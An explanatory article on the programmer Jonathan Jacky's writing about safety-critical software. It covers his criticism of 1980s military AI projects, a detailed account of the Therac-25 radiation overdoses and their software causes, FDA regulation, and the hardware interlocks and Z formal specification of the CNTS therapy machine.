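# Jonathan Jacky on software that endangers lives: the Therac-25, medical devices and military AI

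## Who Jonathan Jacky is and what Jacky wrote

Jonathan Jacky is a programmer and researcher who spent most of a career at the University of Washington in Seattle, much of it writing software to plan and control radiation treatment for cancer. From 1985 Jacky also wrote for the public about safety-critical software, that is, software whose errors can injure or kill people. Some of these pieces argue against US military projects of the 1980s that would have relied on computers, and in part on artificial intelligence, to direct weapons. Others deal with medical machines, above all the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. (The count and the dates come from the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson, in *Medical Devices*.)

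Jacky's first published criticism of military computing appeared in *The Atlantic* in June 1985, the month of the first known Therac-25 overdose. Because a monthly magazine goes to press well before its readers see it, Jacky had already formed a view by the time of the accidents. Any evidence the Therac-25 adds to the case against military AI came later.

### A programmer in a cancer clinic

Jacky trained in biology, engineering and physiology, not computer science. According to a résumé from the 2000s, Jacky earned a first degree in biology and engineering from the California Institute of Technology (1972) and a doctorate in physiology and biophysics from the University of Washington (1977). Jacky's early papers describe laboratory instruments, such as a device for measuring the breathing of unrestrained animals. After three years as a research fellow in pediatrics, Jacky joined the university's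 radiation oncology department as a scientific programmer in 1980, becoming a systems programmer in 1982, a research assistant professor in 1984 and a research scientist in 1991. When the 1985 article appeared, Jacky had about five years of experience in hospital programming and, as far as the résumé shows, no background in weapons work.

Jacky moved to the orthopaedics department in 2002 and spent part of the next two years as a visitor at Microsoft Research. By 2013 Jacky was back in radiation oncology, according to the title slide of a conference talk, *EPICS-based Control System for a Radiation Therapy Machine*. Jacky retired from the university in 2022.

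The Clinical Neutron Therapy System (CNTS) recurs throughout Jacky's career. Risler and Jacky (1990), in *Technical Description of the Clinical Neutron Therapy System*, describe a cyclotron, a circular particle accelerator, that produces beams of protons. The protons produce fast neutrons, which doctors aim at tumours. The facility has treated patients since 1984, and Jacky co-wrote the conference paper on its installation that year.

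Jacky is sometimes introduced, correctly, as the author of the machine's control software, but that software came into use only in July 1999. Jacky, Risler and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Control System for a Radiation Therapy Machine* that the CNTS ran on the manufacturer's hardware and software until the department replaced them. During the years of the Therac-25 accidents, Jacky therefore knew computer-controlled therapy from the perspective of its users and maintainers. Jacky gained experience of building such a control system, from specification to staff training, in the following decade. In the 1980s Jacky's own programs were mostly for treatment planning, where a computer calculates how a proposed set of beams will spread the dose through the body. An error there can also hurt a patient, though the plan goes through other people and other checks before the beam is used.

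### The writings, 1985 to 1997

Jacky's article "The 'Star Wars' Defense Won't Compute" ran in *The Atlantic* in June 1985. It criticized the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a US project, announced in 1983, to shoot down nuclear missiles with weapons based partly in space. Looking back in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky believes that no popular magazine or newspaper had explained before then how badly SDI's software could fail. The article was for readers with no technical training, so it had to explain what artificial intelligence was and why software is hard to trust before making its argument. That autumn, Jacky reported on an MIT debate for the newsletter of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a campaigning group. Four prominent computer scientists had argued over whether SDI's computing could work. *The New York Times* had also covered the debate,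 but Jacky's report gave more of what the speakers said and how the audience reacted.

By then computing professionals could argue about such things in the RISKS Digest, an edited online forum on dangers from computer systems. Peter Neumann has moderated it since its first issue on 1 August 1985, under a committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for the field. Neumann (1986), in *RISKS-1.46*, indexed the first volume, and the index gives a fair picture of what worried the contributors. Much of it concerns SDI. Other entries, on smaller problems, include a stock exchange with no backup computer, recalled engines, false arrests from police databases and, in November 1985, a list of medical software incidents from Leveson.

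Jacky's name first appears in that index on 9 January 1986, beside Gary Chapman's, in an exchange about the physicist Freeman Dyson, whose book *Weapons and Hope* other contributors had been recommending. Jacky's second post, on 19 January, was headed "Man in the loop and magnetic bottles". A "man in the loop" is a human operator who must approve an automatic system's proposed actions, and contributors had argued for much of that month about whether SDI could have one.

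Chapman and David Bellin then edited *Computers in Battle: Will They Work?* (1987), to which Jacky contributed a long chapter on the Strategic Computing Program, a separate military programme run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) that applied artificial intelligence to weapons and battle management. Part of the chapter is a history for non-specialists of how DARPA's money had launched much of American computer science, and what happened to that relationship when the agency turned towards weapons. The chapter is also a polemic, in which Jacky writes of the "blustering responses" of the programme's advocates and of evasions by its apologists among computer scientists. It should not be read as a neutral survey, but Jacky says so openly, which makes the bias easier to allow for. Earlier the same year Jacky had written "Ada's Troubled Debut", on the programming language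 that the US Defense Department had sponsored, for *The Sciences*, a magazine for general readers.

Jacky's own *Bibliography* lists no further article devoted to a weapons programme after 1987, and medical titles become more frequent. They include a 1987 conference paper with Ira Kalet on assuring the quality of critical software and a 1988 piece for the newsletter of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. "Programmed for Disaster: Software Errors That Imperil Lives" appeared in *The Sciences* in September/October 1989. It described the hazard of faulty software to the same general readership, this time with lives at stake in hospitals as well as elsewhere.

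Jacky still considered the military question, but as part of a wider one. In August 1989 Jacky and Douglas Schuler introduced a special section on computing and social responsibility in the monthly magazine Communications of the ACM. They held that people who build computer systems owe duties to everyone the systems will affect, not only to employers and customers. The articles they introduced included one on contributions to weapons technology and another on disabled people.

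The same magazine carried "Risks in Medical Electronics" in December 1990, as a single page in a column drawn from the RISKS Digest. Its readers were professionals who had seen years of alarming anecdotes, and Jacky opened by conceding how little these proved. Jacky wrote that the forum was full of annoying errors, expensive breakdowns and *potential* hazards, but that documented deaths or serious injuries clearly attributed to a computer system's design were very rare. The radiation accidents of 1985 to 1987 were the tragic exception. This claim is more careful than the magazine titles might suggest. Much of Jacky's later argument therefore relies on one unusually well-documented series of accidents.

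Jacky's fullest treatment of the subject is a book chapter, "Safety-Critical Computing: Hazards, Practices, Standards, and Regulation", in *Computerization and Controversy* (1991), a collection on the social effects of computing edited by Charles Dunlop and Rob Kling. A second edition, edited by Kling alone, came out in 1996. Jacky describes the chapter as a review article written while working on the therapy machine. Besides accidents, it covers how engineers work and what the law requires of them. A 1993 contribution to the RISKS Digest cited the chapter to dispute the idea that makers ensure reliability by testing products in a laboratory and that "operator error" is to blame for any later failures.

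Jacky's *The Way of Z: Practical Programming with Formal Methods* (1997) is a textbook for programmers. It teaches Z, a notation based on logic and set theory for writing formal specifications, which are descriptions of what a program must do, precise enough to analyse before anyone writes the program. A specification in Z helps most with mistakes in the requirements, such as a missing case or a wrong assumption about what the program's surroundings will do. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, the standard account, Leveson and Turner (1993) judge that most computer-related accidents stem from such mistakes, and point out that the Therac-25 was fairly unusual in having coding errors at all. Z can help with coding errors only if someone checks the code against the specification.

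### Two beams from one machine

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator, a machine that drove electrons to high energy and sent them towards the patient in a narrow beam. Doctors can treat shallow tumours with the electrons themselves, which lose their energy within a few centimetres of the skin. For deeper tumours they use X-rays, which penetrate further. An accelerator makes X-rays by firing its electrons into a metal target, where they slow sharply as they pass the heavy atoms and give off part of their energy as radiation.

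*Turntable Positioning*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, explains how the Therac-25 delivered both kinds of treatment. The accessories for each kind sat on a rotating table, which the computer turned to bring the right ones into the beam.

- In the electron position, scanning magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration. The computer could set the energy anywhere from 5 to 25 million electron volts.
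- In the X-ray position, the beam struck the target and then passed through a "flattener", a piece shaped like an upside-down ice-cream cone. Only one energy was available, 25 million electron volts.
- In the field-light position there should have been no beam at all. A mirror and a lamp showed the operator where the beam would later fall.

The danger came from the high electron current that the flattener required. X-rays leave the target most intensely along the centre line, and doctors want an even field, so the flattener is a cone whose thick middle absorbs the excess. It absorbs so much that, to deliver a useful dose, the machine needed an electron current (the number of electrons arriving each second) some 100 times greater than for electron treatment.

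An X-ray treatment uses about a hundred times the beam current of an electron treatment, and the target and flattener turn that beam into an ordinary dose. If the turntable is in the wrong place, the electrons may reach the patient directly at the higher current. If the scanning magnets are also out of place, the electrons arrive concentrated on a small spot. The field-light position also lacked an ion chamber, the instrument that measures the dose, because the designers expected no beam there.

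### Interlocks, reliability and safety

An interlock is a device or check that prevents a machine from operating in a dangerous state, such as the switch that cuts the power when someone opens a microwave oven's door. Therapy accelerators traditionally used electromechanical interlocks. The simplest is a switch in the beam's power circuit that closes only when the correct accessory is in place, so it works even if the software has errors.

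The Therac-25's turntable also had three switches, one for each position, but they sent their signals to the computer as a three-bit code. For many of the traditional safeguards, the designers relied on the program to read such signals and decide whether to proceed. The same computer also moved the table. An interlock is most valuable when it fails for different reasons from the thing it guards, but here a single software fault could in principle both misplace the table and prevent the program from detecting the error. In *The Therac-25*, written thirty years later, Leveson (2017) describes this as a habit of the profession rather than one firm's lapse. She writes that many hardware engineers, and some software engineers, trust software so much that they remove the hardware protection. The CNTS team instead kept hard-wired safety mechanisms alongside the program.

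One reason competent engineers would take them out is that it is easy to confuse reliability with safety. Reliability is how seldom a system fails to do its job, and safety is how seldom it does harm. Suppose one therapy machine breaks down in one treatment out of every twenty, always by switching off its beam, so that the patient has to come back the next day. A second machine works properly in 9,999 treatments out of 10,000 and delivers a fatal dose in the remaining one. The second machine fails 500 times less often, even though it is the only one of the two that kills patients.

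Safety and reliability can conflict. Each interlock can stop a treatment, sometimes for no good reason, so adding interlocks tends to make a machine less reliable, and removing them will improve its record until it hurts someone. A long run of uneventful treatments is therefore weak evidence of safety, particularly if the dangerous combination of settings is rare and has not yet come up. A therapy machine is at least harmless with the beam off, so its designers can give up some reliability to make sure it reaches that state. An aircraft in flight has no such harmless state, so a system that merely stops working may be as deadly as one that does the wrong thing.

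## The Therac-25 accidents and what Jacky concluded from them

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state company whose main business was nuclear reactors, made the Therac-25. Hospitals installed eleven of the machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. Some had treated patients since 1983 without a known injury when the first overdose occurred in June 1985. Five more accidents followed. The table uses Leveson and Turner's account of all six, which they pieced together from lawsuits, letters and government files. Doses are in rads, the unit of absorbed radiation used in the accident reports. A single treatment usually gives about 200 rads. A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills half the people who receive it, though the patients in these accidents received their overdoses on a small area.

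| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome | Software error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November | Unknown, possibly the counter error |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | No figure, but well below the 1987 dose | Skin ulcer and grafts; survived | Unknown |
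| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died five months later | Editing error |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died on 1 May | Editing error |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April; already had terminal cancer | Counter error |

All the figures are reconstructions. In the simulated faults, the beam ran for about 0.3 seconds before an interlock cut it off, and the number of pulses it delivered in that time varied enormously between machines.

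The clinics had no way of knowing that the injuries were part of a series. In Marietta, the hospital physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could fire its electron beam without the scanning magnets spreading it. By Still's account, the engineers replied three days later that it could not. In Yakima, the staff were so puzzled by a striped burn on a woman's hip that they X-rayed the heating pad she slept on to see whether its wires matched the stripes, and found that they did not. AECL wrote to the hospital that no malfunction of the Therac-25 could have caused the burn and that there had apparently been no similar cases, although it had investigated the Hamilton injury the summer before.

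### Tyler, March and April 1986

The first Tyler patient had come to the East Texas Cancer Center for his ninth treatment after surgeons removed a tumour from his back. His prescription was 180 rads of electrons. The operator, quick from long practice, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, changed the letter, and pressed return several times to accept the other values, which were correct. The screen showed "beam ready", and she turned the beam on.

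The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on its side listed this as a "dose input 2" error, but no document at the clinic explained the term. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose was either too high or too low. The display showed that only 6 of the 202 requested units had been delivered, which suggested an underdose, so the operator pressed "P", for "proceed", as she had after many earlier stoppages. Such stoppages were routine, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, all apparently underdoses.

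The overdose itself caused the low reading, because the beam was so intense that it saturated the ion chambers, and saturated chambers read low. The operator could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The first shot had felt to the patient like an electric shock, or like hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to find help when the second shot came.

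AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction. According to the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, they also said AECL knew of no overexposures by a Therac-25. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent firm found none, and the clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for a man with skin cancer on his face. "Malfunction 54" appeared again, and this time she heard him moaning over the intercom.

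Hager took the machine out of use and sat down with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They eventually got the message to appear and found that it depended on how fast they edited the prescription. Hager needed practice before he could type fast enough to produce it at will. An AECL engineer who tried the sequence could not reproduce the fault until Hager told him to type faster.

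### How a quick correction went unnoticed

One person wrote the Therac-25's software over several years, according to *Therac-25 software development and design*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article. Parts of it came from a program begun in 1972 for an earlier machine, the Therac-6. Several tasks ran concurrently and passed information through shared variables, with no other way to synchronize. This design can cause race conditions, errors in which the result depends on the timing of events outside the program's control.

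The Tyler error was one of these. Leveson and Turner reconstruct it from the description that AECL gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices:

1. The operator typed "x" and went on to the bottom line of the screen. The keyboard task stored a code for the type and energy of beam in a two-byte variable, and set another variable to show that data entry was complete.
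2. The data-entry routine read one byte of the code, looked up the beam settings for X-rays, and began to set the bending magnets that steer the beam. This took about eight seconds.
3. The magnets needed several pauses, one after another. The pause routine looked for edits only while a certain flag was on, and it switched that flag off at the end of the *first* pause. The program therefore missed any edit made during the later ones.
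4. Within the eight seconds, the operator went back up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom line. The screen now showed electrons, and so did the two-byte code. Another task read the second byte and moved the turntable to its electron position.
5. The data-entry routine finished with the magnets, found that data entry was complete, and handed over to the next stage. It never went back to look up the settings for electrons.

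The turntable was now in place for one treatment while the beam settings were for the other, and the program did not check that they matched. AECL's correction kept the flag on until all the magnets were ready. It also dealt with a weakness in the "complete" variable, which showed only that the cursor had reached the bottom line at some point, even if the operator had since gone back to edit.

### The counter at Yakima

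The second Yakima patient was due to receive 86 rads in all, most of it from X-rays. The operator had rotated the machine's turntable to the field-light position to check the patient's alignment. The operator then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the X-ray target into place, but the machine fired with the field-light mirror still there.

During a typical set-up of the machine, a routine called Set-Up Test ran several hundred times. On each pass it added one to a variable called Class3. A second task read Class3 and checked the turntable's position unless the value was zero, which meant that no check was necessary.

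Class3 occupied one byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255. The program added one to it on each pass, so on every 256th pass it returned to 0 and the program skipped the position check. If the operator gave the "set" command at exactly that moment, the program found no fault on record and let the beam come on.

The tasks started every tenth of a second. If Set-Up Test ran once in each cycle, the gap recurred every 25.6 seconds and lasted a tenth of a second, so a command given at a random moment had about a 1 in 256 chance of falling into it. Operators must have pressed "set" many thousands of times, yet only one accident is certain to have happened this way, with Hamilton as a possible second. Some further condition presumably had to hold, but the published explanation does not include one.

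The correction was trivial. Class3 only had to be nonzero, so AECL changed the program to store a fixed value there instead of a running count.

### Why the Therac-20 hurt nobody

The Therac-20, an earlier machine that AECL built with a French partner, contained the same editing error as the Therac-25. AECL had reused the Therac-20's routines for electron treatment in the Therac-25. Nobody knew the Therac-20 had the error until Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, heard about the Tyler accidents and looked for it.

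Borger's Therac-20 served a school for radiation therapists. Whenever a new class started, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble disappeared for months. Borger noticed that new students made all sorts of mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and that certain sequences of corrections blew the fuses. The program was making the same error as the Therac-25's, but the Therac-20 had separate electrical circuits that monitored the scanning of the electron beam and kept the beam from coming on.

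This is the closest thing in the record to a controlled experiment, because two machines ran much the same faulty code and only one had independent hardware protection. The machines differed in other ways too, but the protective circuits directly explain why the error blew fuses on one machine and killed patients on the other. The circuits also kept the error hidden, because for years the blown fuses looked like an electrical nuisance rather than a sign of faulty software.

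### AECL's four in a billion

AECL had analysed the Therac-25's safety in March 1983 using a fault tree. This is a diagram that starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it, so that an analyst can combine their probabilities. AECL assigned a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode" and 10⁻¹¹ to selecting the wrong energy, but its report didn't justify either number.

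Leveson and Turner give no unit for these figures. If the first was a chance per treatment, the wrong mode would occur once in 250 million treatments. Eleven machines, each giving 30 treatments a day, 250 days a year, would take about 3,000 years to give that many. At Tyler, a mismatch between the two modes injured two patients in three weeks.

The report stated that testing had reduced programming errors, and its analysis excluded any that remained. It also assumed that errors in running the program came from faulty hardware or from random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. So the 4 × 10⁻⁹ was an estimate of how often a failing component would make a *correct* program choose the wrong mode. It might have been a good estimate. The accidents do not contradict it, because no component failed at Tyler.

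A later figure from AECL probably did more harm. After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected a faulty switch on the turntable, although it could not reproduce the fault. It redesigned the switch arrangement and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by at least five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000. Three months later, the first Yakima patient developed her striped burn. The staff did not believe she had received an overdose, and their physicist later cited AECL's figure as a reason.

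After the accidents, AECL included software in its next analysis, but it used a single failure rate for every kind of software error. Leveson and Turner compare this to assuming that every possible fault in a car is equally likely. AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the most dangerous parts of the code. The consultant found no faulty path through the scanning and energy-selection routines but could not be very confident in them because they were so complex. According to the article's sidebar *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, the work led to ten hardware changes, the most important of which were interlocks to back up the software in those two functions.

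### Jacky's guess

Jacky read about the Tyler accidents in *The New York Times* on 21 June 1986 and wrote to the RISKS Digest the same day. The post appeared two days later in *RISKS-3.11* (1986), which is numbered 12 in its own header. Jacky called the news a "VERY SCARY STORY" and explained why a specialist would find it hard to believe. Therapy machines gave about 100 rads a minute, so a dose of 25,000 rads would take more than four hours, but these patients had received theirs in seconds. Jacky's first reaction was that no machine could physically do this.

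In the post, Jacky then offers an explanation that he labels as speculation about an unfamiliar machine. X-ray treatment probably needs a much stronger electron current than electron treatment. When the operator selects X-rays, the target drops into the beam and the current rises. Perhaps the current had risen before the target was in place. There ought to have been an interlock to prevent this. Jacky supposes that the programmers saw no need to guard against the danger themselves because electromechanical interlocks had always done so.

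The physics was right. X-ray treatment did need far more current, and the machine had used the current for one kind of treatment with the turntable in the position for the other. Working this out from a newspaper story in one day was impressive.

Jacky had the sequence wrong, partly because he was answering a *Boston Globe* report in which, by his summary, the operator changed from electrons to X-rays. At Tyler she changed from X-rays to electrons. The turntable had already reached the position she wanted, and no target was still moving into place. A short delay before firing would have fixed the fault Jacky imagined but not the real one.

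Jacky also assumed that the computer had been added on top of the old interlocks, as it had been on the Therac-20. On the Therac-25, AECL had left many of them out, so the interlock that Jacky thought might have been broken did not exist. Jacky made this mistake even though he worked in a radiation therapy department and was already suspicious of software. The Tyler operator had learned in training that there were "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

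The computer scientist David Parnas had come closer on the software itself. Jacky paraphrased him as saying that the system should have rejected an inconsistent set of instructions, and that fast typing had exposed a synchronisation problem. Leveson and Turner's account supports both points. Neither Parnas nor Jacky could have known about the counter, which AECL found only after the last accident. Jacky wrote that these were the first overdoses of this kind they had heard of, but three others had already happened.

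### The articles of 1989 and 1990, and Leveson's objection

In the subtitle of his 1989 article, Jacky named only "software errors" as the danger. He framed the problem more broadly in his 1990 column for *Inside RISKS*, where he used "very rare" to describe cases that could be traced "unequivocally" to the design or implementation of a computer-controlled *system*, which covers a missing interlock as well as a faulty line of code.

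The standard is also strict. Taken individually, only three of the six overdoses clearly meet it, because nobody can say which errors caused the other three. The number of known cases also depends on who has to report them. Leveson and Turner cite a study by Congress's auditors which found that the FDA knew of less than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions that occurred in hospitals. *Thirty Years After Therac-25, Rad. Problems Abound* (The Tech, 2010) describes a later case in Texas, where a physicist who had complained of overwork missed a mistake and the patient suffered severe radiation injuries. Nobody told the authorities, because no rule required it. Jacky's "very rare" fairly describes the documented cases, but it is a poor guide to how many people such systems had hurt.

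Leveson and Turner complain that most earlier accounts of the Therac-25 blamed only a software error. They argue that if a software error were the whole cause, the only remedies would be perfect software, which is impossible, or no software at all. They blame a combination of AECL's failure to follow up reports of injuries, its removal of hardware interlocks, poor programming practice and unrealistic risk figures. The repairs support their argument. AECL changed the switches after the Hamilton accident, and the overdoses continued. After the Tyler accidents, it told clinics to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and disable the switch underneath with electrical tape. Nine months later, a different error injured the second Yakima patient.

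Jacky's arguments hold up fairly well against this. In the 1986 post, Jacky asked almost at once why no interlock had stopped the beam, which is a question about the whole machine, and the 1990 wording allows the same answer. Jacky's guess leaves out the company's conduct: the unanswered reports, the assurances to hospitals, and the numbers that appear invented. Leveson and Turner knew about these because they had the correspondence. Even they had to infer much about how AECL wrote its software, and they call its practices only "presumably" below standard. The evidence for the missing interlocks is much firmer because of the Therac-20.

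### How far six accidents can carry an argument

The Therac-25's software had worked "tens of thousands of times" before it overdosed anyone, according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, an online summary of the case. The six accidents therefore show that software can contain a lethal error despite years of testing and a long record of normal use. One example would be enough to establish this, and here there are two errors whose mechanisms are well understood.

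The accidents cannot show how common such errors are, or that software is more dangerous than the hardware it replaced. Estimating how common the errors are would require a count of all comparable machines and treatments, including those without problems, and reliable reporting of failures. The two known errors may not be typical of software failures, because both were coding errors. In 2017 Leveson traced almost all accidents involving software to flawed requirements, a stronger claim than she and Turner had made in 1993.

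In the same review, Leveson considers what had changed in the intervening decades. Recording what a machine does has become easy. The Therac-25's small memory left little room for it, while engineers now have more data than they can readily interpret. Leveson finds much less progress on interlocks and risk figures. She writes that in every software-related accident she had investigated or read about in thirty years, someone had used a probabilistic assessment to persuade decision makers that the accident could not happen. Because she draws only on accidents, her evidence leaves out the assessments that turned out to be right.

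Her counterexample is the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence and so excludes predicted probabilities. The Navy had been losing a submarine every three years on average. It set up the programme after the loss of the *Thresher* in 1963, and in the next 54 years it lost none of the submarines the programme covered. The ban on probabilities was only one part of the programme, so this record cannot show how much of the improvement came from the ban. But the Navy's experience is evidence that engineers can make decisions about a dangerous system without a figure like AECL's 4 × 10⁻⁹.

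## Regulation, engineering practice and the machine Jacky helped build

In the early 1980s, a maker could get a new medical device past the FDA and onto the American market either by putting it through rigorous testing or by showing that it was equivalent to something already on sale, which was much cheaper. About 94 per cent of devices entered the market through equivalence in 1984, according to *FDA*, a background page on the teaching site Computing Cases. The Therac-25 had done so in 1983, when the FDA accepted it as equivalent to earlier devices because AECL had based its software on theirs.

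This had some basis, because much of the code was the same. But comparing the Therac-25's program with the Therac-20's would not have revealed the difference that mattered, that the Therac-25 lacked the earlier machine's protective circuits.

Once a device was on sale, the agency had fairly modest powers. It could declare a product defective and require a corrective action plan, publicly advise hospitals to stop using the product, and recommend a recall, but it could not force one.

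### The corrective action plan

AECL was still revising its plan for the Tyler accidents when the second Yakima patient received an overdose in January 1987. On 10 February the FDA declared the Therac-25 defective under US law and told AECL that the plan was insufficient. The agency's letter, which Leveson and Turner quote at length, asked for a hardware interlock on the turntable and for corrections to three software problems. One was the fault at Yakima. The FDA had learned of the other two separately:

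- If an operator gave the beam-on command and then tried to edit the prescription, the program could mistake some of the editing keys for a carriage return and start the exposure.
- If the prescribed dose was below a preset value, the program replaced it with a value from a "phantom table" and did not tell the operator.

The FDA also wanted AECL to advise hospitals to stop routine treatments until the repairs were complete. Canada's regulators made a similar demand, and the advice stood until August.

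In an internal memo the same month, the director of the FDA's radiological products division explained why repairs to the software were not enough. He wrote that his staff could not possibly find every way in which the software might fail. They could reasonably expect the plan to fix the faults found at Tyler, but given the machine's history, he had no confidence that it was free of other dangerous faults.

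Hardware can limit the damage from an error even when nobody knows what the error is. AECL agreed to add a circuit that detected an unsafe level of radiation and shut off the beam after a single pulse. It also added a sensor for the turntable's position, which several groups had recommended after the Hamilton accident.

The plan went through five revisions. In the correspondence, AECL reversed the "high" and "low" signals in one description of a circuit. At a meeting with users in March, AECL's quality assurance manager said the company had tested its changes but had not documented the tests. He said two outside experts had reviewed the software, but he could not name them. Users asked to see the source code, and AECL refused. Later, AECL sent the FDA test results meant to show that the editing correction worked, but the FDA's reviewer found that they showed it did not. AECL said a technician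 had filled in the form incorrectly.

Miller, who directed the FDA division that enforced standards, wrote in 1987 that the agency still could not be certain it had found every software problem that might cause a wrong dose, but it was confident that the new safety features would prevent a catastrophe if the software failed again. This seems the right position for a regulator to take, since the FDA had much better evidence that the safety features would work than it could ever have had that every software problem had been found.

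### Would stricter rules have helped?

By 1991 the FDA was inspecting software much more closely. *FDA-HIMA Conference on Regulation of Software* (Horn, 1991) summarised the new approach for readers of the RISKS Digest. A maker could still claim equivalence, but the depth of the review now depended on how badly the device could hurt someone. For a minor risk, the FDA would probably accept a detailed development plan and defensible methods. If a failure could kill, the FDA examined all the test results and demanded a thorough hazard analysis. It approved no particular method of writing software, so a maker could not be sure in advance that its work would pass.

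The FDA still grades software by risk. Its 2023 guidance, *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions*, recommends fuller documentation if a software fault could cause death or serious injury. Makers have to judge this without counting any protective measures, so adding an interlock does not reduce the documentation they should submit.

Horn's examples also show the burden such rules can impose. Inspectors cited a drug manufacturer over a single PC that ran a statistics package, although the company did not use the PC to control production or determine quality. They listed seven faults, including irregular backups and no procedure for managing disk space. The new attention to software had more serious effects on vendors of blood bank software, which tracked donations. About a third of them had closed, many apparently unaware that their databases counted as medical devices.

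Leveson and Turner worried that strict standards could hold back progress or lock in outdated techniques, and that a company that had met the standard might feel it had done its duty. They nevertheless expected that more accidents like the Therac-25's would make certification of software engineers inevitable, because a couple of programming courses do not qualify anyone to write safety-critical software. But a simple rule requiring a computer science degree would have excluded Jacky, the main author of the CNTS software.

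Jacky's work on the CNTS suggests that regulators should examine design decisions as well as code. In their 2001 report, Jacky and colleagues blame the radiation accidents on poor choices about which jobs to give to the computer, to traditional mechanisms and to human operators, or on a failure to make those choices deliberately. A coding standard would not catch such a mistake. *Toward a Dependability Case Language and Workflow for a Radiation Therapy System*, a later paper Jacky wrote with Ernst, Grossman and others, directly addresses compliance without safety. They accept the computer scientist Daniel Jackson's argument that good practices alone cannot guarantee a dependable system. They want the builders to produce an explicit argument that the system is safe, with evidence for each step, in a form that outsiders can audit.

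This is a good answer to the complaint about box-ticking, but it does not make regulation any cheaper, because someone has to write the argument and the regulator needs staff who can find its flaws. Twenty years after Horn's post, *Trustworthy Medical Device Software* (Fu, 2011) reported a complaint that the equivalence review was still mostly a checklist. Fu also found that software caused 11.3 per cent of device recalls between 1999 and 2005, up from 6 per cent between 1983 and 1997. The rise is weak evidence that software was getting worse, because more devices contained software, including more than half of those on the US market by 2006.

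### Who controls the beam

The CNTS team organised its design around one safety requirement. The beam may come on, or stay on, only when the machine's actual settings match a stored prescription that the operator has selected and approved. The team considered software laborious to write and hard to get right, so it used software only where the amount of data left no practical alternative. Jacky describes the resulting division of work:

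- **Non-programmable hardware.** Relays and similar parts can turn off the beam without any computer. Hardware also adds up the dose and stops the beam when it reaches the prescribed amount.
- **Simple controllers.** Small computers with fixed programs run the motors and read the instruments. Industrial logic controllers handle switches, lamps and relays.
- **General-purpose computers.** These retrieve the prescription, send its settings to the controllers and compare them with the settings that the controllers report. The beam passes between forty movable steel leaves, which shape it to fit the tumour, so a prescription contains far too many numbers for relays to check.

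Two or more computers must act together to start anything dangerous, but any one of them can return the equipment to a safe state. If a computer crashes, local hardware turns off the beam and disables the motors. On the Therac-25, a single computer moved the turntable, read its position and controlled whether the beam could come on.

The CNTS also avoids the situation that led to the Tyler accidents, because operators cannot edit a prescription at the treatment console and so cannot change it while the machine is partway through acting on it. To change even one leaf setting, staff have to transfer a complete new version from the treatment planning program, which must be inconvenient at times.

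The comparison is somewhat unfair to AECL. The CNTS treatment room receives only neutrons, at a single energy, so the program cannot substitute a beam a hundred times stronger for a weak one. The dose rate is also low enough that the patient receives almost no radiation after the command to stop. AECL wanted one machine to deliver two kinds of treatment, which made its problem harder and gave it more reason to keep the interlocks.

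Even with all this hardware, the software can kill a patient. Ernst and colleagues point out that the program might load a prescription incorrectly and deliver too much radiation. The relays would be working perfectly, but they would receive no signal to open.

### One rule in Z

Jacky's team wrote the control program's formal specification in Z. Jacky, in *Formal Safety Analysis of the Control Program for a Radiation Therapy Machine*, gives one of its rules in English: if the beam is on, all the leaves are within tolerance of their prescribed positions. In simplified notation, the rule looks like this:

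beam = on ⇒ ∀ leaf • |actual(leaf) − prescribed(leaf)| ≤ tolerance

The arrow means "implies" and the upside-down A means "for every". The rule is broken only when the beam is on and at least one leaf is too far out. When the beam is off, the leaves can be anywhere. A rule that must hold at all times is called an invariant.

The specification also describes each operation that can change the machine's state, giving the conditions under which the operation may begin and the resulting state. To prove the design safe, the team had to show that the machine starts in a safe state and that no operation can take it from a safe state to an unsafe one.

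Suppose the design has two operations. "Turn on beam" may begin only when every leaf is in place, and it does not move them, so the invariant still holds. "Move leaf" may begin at any time. If the beam is already on, moving a leaf out of place breaks the invariant. The designer can find this error without writing any code or imagining the sequence of keystrokes that would cause the accident, and can correct it by allowing "move leaf" to begin only when the beam is off.

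The real specification was 2,103 lines of Z, with 410 variables and 105 operations. The team therefore had to examine 105 operations instead of a practically infinite number of ways the program might run. Jacky calls the work "tedious but quite feasible". Software tools caught some simpler mistakes, and another tool explored every possible order of events in a much simplified version of the program. But people did the most important check mostly by eye, comparing the operations against the safety rules.

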